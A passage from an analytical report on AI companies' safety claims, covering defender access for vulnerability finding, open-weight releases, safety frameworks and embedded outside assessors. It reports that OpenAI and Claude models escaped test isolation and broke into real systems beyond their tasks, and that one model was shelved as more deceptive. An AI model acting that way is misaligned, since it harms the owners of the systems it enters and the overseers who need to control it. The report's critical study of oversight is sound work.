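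| 6. Restriction | partly | it has withdrawn and paused models, but has named no rate of harm that would make it narrow public access |
| 7. Withdrawal | yes | it can replace a model on its own servers within days |
| 8. Say or remedy | partly | injured people can sue, but people outside the company have little say before a release |

OpenAI could improve its results on the second and third tests with fairly little extra work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, so the company already works in stages. It could add a stage in which a randomly chosen tenth of users get a new model three months before everyone else. If it counted serious incidents in both groups and let outsiders check the count, it would directly measure the new model's effects on its users. Randomising whole towns or school districts would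 also measure effects on people who don't use the model.

OpenAI has recently done more to provide outside access than most companies in the historical cases. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This resembles the access that Meta gave academics in 2020, which was valuable but depended on the company's permission. The assessors are also examining whether the models and safeguards work, not whether having more users makes anybody safer.

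A company that earns more as more people use its product is tested hardest when it has to restrict that use. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update probably cost OpenAI little, since users went back to an earlier version. OpenAI has made more expensive decisions about training and about a planned model, but those restrained development rather than taking a popular product away from people who already had it. OpenAI explains in its newsletter that advertising can support access for the vast majority of users, who may never pay for a subscription. Six months after it introduced advertisements in ChatGPT, it had tens of thousands of advertisers and was about to expand into 31 more European markets. Because free users now bring in money, limiting their access would cost OpenAI more than it would have when they were only an expense.

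Withdrawal is the only test with a clear pass, and that result applies only to models that stay on OpenAI's servers. If the flattering version of GPT-4o had been open-weight, anyone who downloaded it in April 2025 could still be running it.

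## AI developers on giving defenders access and releasing open models

By May 2026, an AI model had found a flaw in a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have exploited the flaw to make a fake bank website look genuine. The library's developers have since fixed it, which protects bank customers who have never used a chatbot.

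Cases like this support the claim that wider access to AI also protects people who do not use it. The effect resembles that of a vaccine that blocks transmission, except that no level of use makes everyone else safe. This is because a virus spreads by chance contact, while an attacker can search for the one hospital that has not installed the fix.

### From finding a flaw to closing it

Fixing a software flaw takes four steps. Someone finds it, then confirms that it is real and reports it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix, and everyone who runs the software installs it. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for about 90 days to give the others time to write and install the fix.

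Suppose a group of programs contains 1,200 serious flaws, and defenders get a powerful AI model six months before attackers have anything as good. Defenders find 400 flaws a month and report 100. Maintainers repair 40 a month, and users take a month to install each repair. When the attackers catch up, defenders have found every flaw, but users have installed repairs for only 200, the ones that maintainers repaired in the first five months.

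| Change to the example | Flaws closed when attackers catch up | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,000 |
| Defenders find flaws twice as fast | 200 | 1,000 |
| Maintainers repair twice as fast | 400 | 800 |
| Attackers catch up after 12 months instead of 6 | 440 | 760 |

Better AI for finding flaws makes no difference here, because repair is the slowest step. Faster repairs help, and so does delaying attackers' access to the same ability. Even the best row may overstate how well defenders do, since an attacker sometimes needs only one unrepaired flaw.

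### OpenAI's "defender's window"

OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint, which describes a "defender's window", is about this head start. In it, OpenAI asks governments to require three groups to secure their own systems: AI developers, companies that host models, and organisations that use them. OpenAI also lists underfunded maintenance among the old problems that governments and companies should fix, which is sensible if repair is the slow step.

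The blueprint draws partly on an accident at OpenAI. During internal tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The accident shows that a developer can endanger outsiders before it releases a model. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, concedes that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

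OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* defines the window as the lead that defenders with the newest models have over attackers with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In August 2026 Brockman said open-weight models were only a few months behind in hacking ability, so the window may be shorter than the six months in the example.

OpenAI also reports on a security drive across its own systems, which shows how much work the later steps take. The company mobilised more than 250 people and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. More than a third of the findings were duplicates. Follow-up checks found that some repairs had been added to the code but had not reached every machine. Getting repairs onto every machine will probably be harder for a small water utility than it was for a wealthy company in a hurry.

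### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing to give about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because, it said, no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

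Anthropic reports that it and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in about the first month. Outsiders cannot check most of that total because the details remain private. Some partners repaired their own software quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

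Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects by May. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as rated. The next table gives Anthropic's own records for flaws of every severity.

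| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Recorded as fixed | Share of reports fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 217 | 4% |
| Late November | not given | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The November figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*. The jump from 217 to 629 with no new reports suggests that Anthropic updated its records or changed how it counts, not that maintainers sped up.

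*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, traces 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic. Since an entry often appears alongside a repair, the figure of 217 was probably too low. But even 629 repairs are few compared with nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and VulnCheck calls the result a "staggering failure".

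That is too harsh, because most of the 38,000 are unchecked and the count leaves out repairs that partners made to their own code. Anthropic had also marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Users are just as safe if other people found and fixed those flaws first, but the duplicates also suggest that Anthropic's lead in finding flaws is small.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could be just as low if Glasswing had worked and users had installed the fixes before attackers learned of the flaws. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing attacks on software that Anthropic had scanned with attacks on similar software that it had not. Anthropic could make this comparison possible by scanning the remaining projects in random order.

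The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic expects the public to trust it without details. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret is reasonable because publishing it would help attackers. That reason no longer applies once most users have installed a fix, and Anthropic has promised to publish much more then.

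Anthropic blames the delay on a shortage of people to check reports and write repairs. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. In October it announced free scans for open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its findings. According to VulnCheck, the new service leaves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports and confirmed 6 as minor flaws, with 9 still to assess. A service that finds flaws faster can slow down repairs if volunteers spend their time dismissing false alarms.

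From January 2027, Anthropic plans to keep serious flaws private for only 30 days. This may lead maintainers who have time to fix flaws sooner. If maintainers don't have time, attackers could learn about more flaws that are still unfixed.

### Defenders first, or everyone?

Glasswing gives people who can repair important software early access to a model. Its success would not show that everyone should have that model, because a general release would also give it to attackers.

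The AI companies mostly act on this distinction. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions, days after delaying another model because of its hacking abilities. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that in November the company limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. At least for the strongest models, these decisions are hard to reconcile with Lehane's claim that broad access itself makes people safer.

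In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) thinks such limits make people less safe. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can test their own software before they release it. He also argues that attackers will avoid a model that runs on a company's servers, because the company's staff can watch for abuse and block them. Attackers can use open-weight models instead. He would therefore make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring.

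His argument depends on how much public access speeds up repairs, as the invented example shows. Suppose a public release lets attackers catch up after three months instead of six, and each month that a flaw stays open after they catch up counts as one flaw-month of exposure. If maintainers keep repairing 40 flaws a month, exposure rises from 12,500 flaw-months under defender-only access to about 15,700. But if public access doubles the rate of repair, exposure falls to about 6,800. Exposure is the same under both policies if public release makes repairs just over a fifth faster. This calculation treats every flaw-month as equally dangerous, though the first weeks after attackers catch up may be the worst.

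Saxe could therefore be right, and some evidence suggests that public models speed up repairs. Companies using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, by Anthropic's count. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Brockman asked a public OpenAI model to examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour.

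However, both examples involved models that were weaker at attack than the ones the companies held back. The examples support giving everybody a good model and selected defenders a better one, which is roughly the present arrangement. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic sorted defenders into three tiers of access in October. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster repairs would go if the strongest models were public too.

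Equal access may also help attackers more than defenders. *One does not simply defend agentically*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. A hospital has to test a repair before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, while an attacker loses little if an attempt fails. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* accordingly asks for money and hands-on help as well as models, starting with essential services. It proposes measuring progress by how many organisations are protected and whether the repairs work, which would be more useful than counting the flaws found.

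### The safety case for open weights

Meta made the best-known argument for open models in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open models should be safer because many people could examine them. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. Openness, he added, would stop a few companies from holding all the power. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 the company launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights.

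The argument from inspection is partly right. Outsiders who have a model's weights can run any test, study its internal workings and publish the results without asking the developer. But weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code, so a dangerous behaviour may go unnoticed for a long time. Inspection also does not require releasing the weights to everyone. A law could give qualified researchers access under secure conditions, as European law does with some social media data.

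If researchers find a fault in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

The argument that open models spread power is more about who controls AI than who gets hurt. OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), which accompanied the company's own open models, called for AI to be available to as many people as possible, "not concentrated in the hands of the few". Its other reasons were mainly lower costs, faster innovation and American influence. Those may be good reasons, but they do not identify an injury that open weights would prevent.

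Saxe describes a more specific danger. If American companies stop releasing strong open models, he expects businesses to run Chinese ones, which would then execute commands on servers throughout the economy. He thinks this risk is much greater than the risk from the extra help American open models would give attackers. He estimates neither risk, and a business could avoid both by paying for a closed model. Zuckerberg's point about computing power has a similar gap, because the institutions with the most computing power are not the easiest to break into.

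### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, but it can change the model beforehand. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model trained without cyberattack material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

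Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The remaining gain probably came from general programming skill, because knowing how software works also means knowing how it fails. Removing much more might have required making the model worse at programming. Ordinary users seem to have lost little. Moonshot says the model rivals the best American ones at coding, and in early December it led the open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

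Trimming the model also makes it less useful to defenders who download it, because attackers and defenders need much the same skill to find a flaw. Moonshot could have reduced this loss by keeping the untrimmed version on its own servers for approved defenders.

Attackers may also be able to undo the removal. Saxe notes that they can strip the safety training from open weights and then train the model further for their own purposes. Leaving material out should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because the attacker has to supply what is missing. Outsiders can now test how much harder it is. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures when the model was announced, but the company published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot can no longer withdraw the model if a test finds it too dangerous.

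### Four of the tests applied

| Test | Early access for defenders | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanism | yes: a repaired flaw protects everyone who installs the repair | partly: inspection could reveal faults, but spreading power is not a safety mechanism |
| 3. Alternative | partly: the companies explain why they did not release to everyone, but have not compared the results | no: developers have not compared open release with secure access for researchers |
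| 4. Detection | partly: Anthropic publishes reports and repairs, but nobody has measured attacks prevented | partly: anyone can test the model, but nobody can monitor private copies |
| 7. Withdrawal | yes: the company can cut off a customer | no |

OpenAI's April plan passes the withdrawal test only for future use. The plan relies on being able to limit or revoke access after misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Revoking access would not erase what a dishonest customer had already learned about other people's software.

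Supporters of open weights see the impossibility of recall as one of the benefits. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or comes under pressure from a government. A permanent release also adds little harm if attackers can already download an equally capable model elsewhere. The objection that a release cannot be undone is therefore strongest against the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability.

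The developer of such a model could first offer it to defenders from its own servers and publish the weights later. In the invented example, each month of delay would let defenders fix another 40 flaws, as long as no competitor released a similar model in the meantime.

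## AI developers on governing themselves

AI companies often cite rules they set for themselves as a reason their growth is safe. A developer might, for example, give defenders a model months before publishing its weights. Companies also test models for dangerous abilities, publish safety frameworks saying what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and promise to hold back if their safeguards are inadequate. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI would "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard". He called safety "what allows progress to go further and benefit more people".

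A company can keep its own rules faithfully and still be dangerous if the rules are weak.

### Why Anthropic wants to be at the frontier

Anthropic gives a further reason for a careful company to grow. In its constitution, a January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, it argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be among the leading developers rather than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". It adds that commercial success pays for research on the strongest models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the dangers of its models and, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company.

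The argument assumes that powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic. It also assumes that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful, and that this outweighs any pressure to hurry that it puts on them by competing.

A careful company's effect on its rivals can matter more than its own carefulness. Suppose three careless companies each have a 4% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, or about 12% together. If a careful company with a 1% chance joins them, the total rises to about 13%. The newcomer makes the world safer only if it cuts each rival's risk by more than a twelfth, to below about 3.7%. If its competition instead makes the rivals rush, and their risk rises to 5% each, the total is about 16%.

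Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences its rivals. It published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within the next eight months. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. But nobody seems to have measured how much Anthropic's models have sped up its competitors, so it is unknown whether the overall effect is positive or negative.

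### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. That October, OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress and described the Preparedness Framework it was developing, which became its main set of safety rules.

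*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, scored all 16 companies using a detailed rubric based on the commitments. Companies got credit only for what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

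A company that scores zero on disclosure may still have kept its promise. It may protect its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. Scores also depend on how specific the scorers require a disclosure to be. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI a zero for explaining how it acquires training data, although the company had named several general sources. Still, a promise that outsiders cannot check gives them little reason to accept faster growth.

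The pledge that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was stricter. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of the resulting frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability level at which development would pause, although the Seoul pledge had asked for something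 close to this.

This study graded documents, so it has the same limitation as the audits of Responsible Care. A developer might behave better or worse than its framework requires.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 the company rewrote the framework and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It also said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act. It instead promised regular public risk reports and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

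The first reason is serious because, in the invented example, the world could become more dangerous if the careful company left and its rivals went back to their old habits. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and if they all do, none will stop. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

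A promise to pause is most valuable when keeping it is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to bear that expense. However, Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI later reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI announced its slowdown on 18 August 2026. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

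According to its newsletter, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The company wrote that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

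The new safeguards also cost money. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. At that rate, the same chips can do about a sixth less training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

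In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

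Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale, but they could not tell how much computing power the training pause left idle or how much it delayed the next model. The pause took place inside OpenAI's data centres, and press reports such as *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) relied on the company's announcement.

The shelved release is therefore better evidence of restraint than the training slowdown. It also resulted from a test, whereas OpenAI slowed its training only after its models had broken into another company's systems. Neither decision shows that the Preparedness Framework was adequate, since OpenAI began rewriting it that August.

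Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that a more basic obstacle to checking such decisions is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can form their own view. Publishing it would also let a company copy a rival's safeguard and find out whether it works.

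### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has done much of the outside checking. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

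Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

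The claim that good rules make growth safe is harder to support if models are safe mostly because they are weak. In that case, last year's clean record is little evidence that next year's models will be safe.

A second review, in November, used far more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. That may be sensible when the science is young, but it means the company wrote the limit, revised it and judged whether its own models had reached it.

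Giving METR more access did not let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real safety concern, but a company could give the same reason to protect its trade secrets. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations.

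Preparing for outside review can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR came across transcripts of a fourth incident, which the search had missed and which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

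In all four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to this error, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Its reviews were nevertheless quite critical, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close. The objection about authority is harder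 to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* argued that outside assessments help validate safety claims and "protect against blind spots". A year later the company announced that it was embedding outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. It also reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run.

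NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the access OpenAI gave four organisations fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

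If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than the veto Ethyl held over the Bureau of Mines study, but they could still discourage an engineer who wants to raise a problem without the employer knowing.

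OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet the promise. Rivals may copy Anthropic's promises more readily than they carry them out, which weakens the case that Anthropic influences other frontier developers.

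### Two public challenges

David Robinson led the transparency work of OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as models grow more capable. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies "don't know how" to work this way, "but other people do."

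OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's comparison is useful but incomplete. Reactor engineers can list most of the parts that might fail, but OpenAI concedes in its proposal for AI safety cases that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Backup layers can still help when the list of failures is incomplete. For example, a second barrier could keep a model off the internet even if it got past the first in a way nobody predicted.

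On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cite its decision to drop the pause commitments. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

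The number of signatures does not show how dangerous Anthropic's models are. But the charge of racing targets the weakest part of the frontier argument, the assumption that a careful company does not speed up the others. Anthropic has publicly answered that the industry should slow down together, a case Amodei made in September and Altman backed. A company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still race until one is agreed, so this answer explains Anthropic's conduct without showing that it is safe.

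### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Most of these duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

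The law makes a company's voluntary promise binding, but the company still writes the promise and can change it if it publishes its reasons. This could give developers an incentive to promise less.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

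In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how its practices match the two laws. According to this document, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the legal duties, does not depend on the amount of computing used in training. A company's own rules can therefore cover models that the law does not, but the company can rewrite those rules at any time.

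The mandatory national rules that Lehane called for in September would cover only the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills that were awaiting the governor's decision. One would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would set standards for AI auditors. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He wanted companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into during testing.

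OpenAI has since called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would qualify to pass it. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies' own rules already make growth safe, because OpenAI concedes that competition can penalise a company for following those rules.

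### Closer to chemicals than to nuclear power

| Check | AI developers in late 2026 | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | leading American developers, but not every strong rival | Responsible Care |
| Outcomes | companies disclose incidents, with no public rate | Responsible Care, without the emissions database |
| Inspector | assessors whom the company invites, on terms it agrees | between the two |
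| Penalty | fines under some laws, nothing for dropping a pledge | Responsible Care |

INPO includes every American nuclear operator, but some developers of strong AI models, such as Moonshot, did not sign the Seoul pledge. The pledge would therefore not cover some strong models even if every signer complied fully.

Outcomes are harder to measure in AI than in either older industry. AI has no counterpart to the federal emissions database. California now receives incident reports from AI developers and must publish anonymous yearly summaries starting in 2027. The summaries may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but readers will not be able to calculate a harm rate without data on how much AI is used, or compare companies.

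AI companies most resemble the nuclear industry in how they are inspected. METR gets far more access to internal data than Responsible Care required before 2005, and a frightening accident prompted much of the companies' recent openness to outsiders, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. But INPO inspects every site on a fixed schedule and grades it against the others, whereas AI assessors mostly examine one company at a time, on questions agreed with that company.

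AI companies also have less shared interest in safety than nuclear operators do. A customer who loses trust in one chatbot can quickly switch to another, so one company's accident may increase its rivals' sales.

The biggest gap in AI developers' self-governance is the lack of an outside penalty for breaking commitments. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, no industry body could expel it and no American regulator could order it to keep the promise. Nuclear operators that defy INPO risk losing their insurance and, ultimately, their permission to operate. Shared thresholds like those OpenAI proposes could carry a similar penalty if someone other than the developer decided when a model had failed and could stop its training or release.
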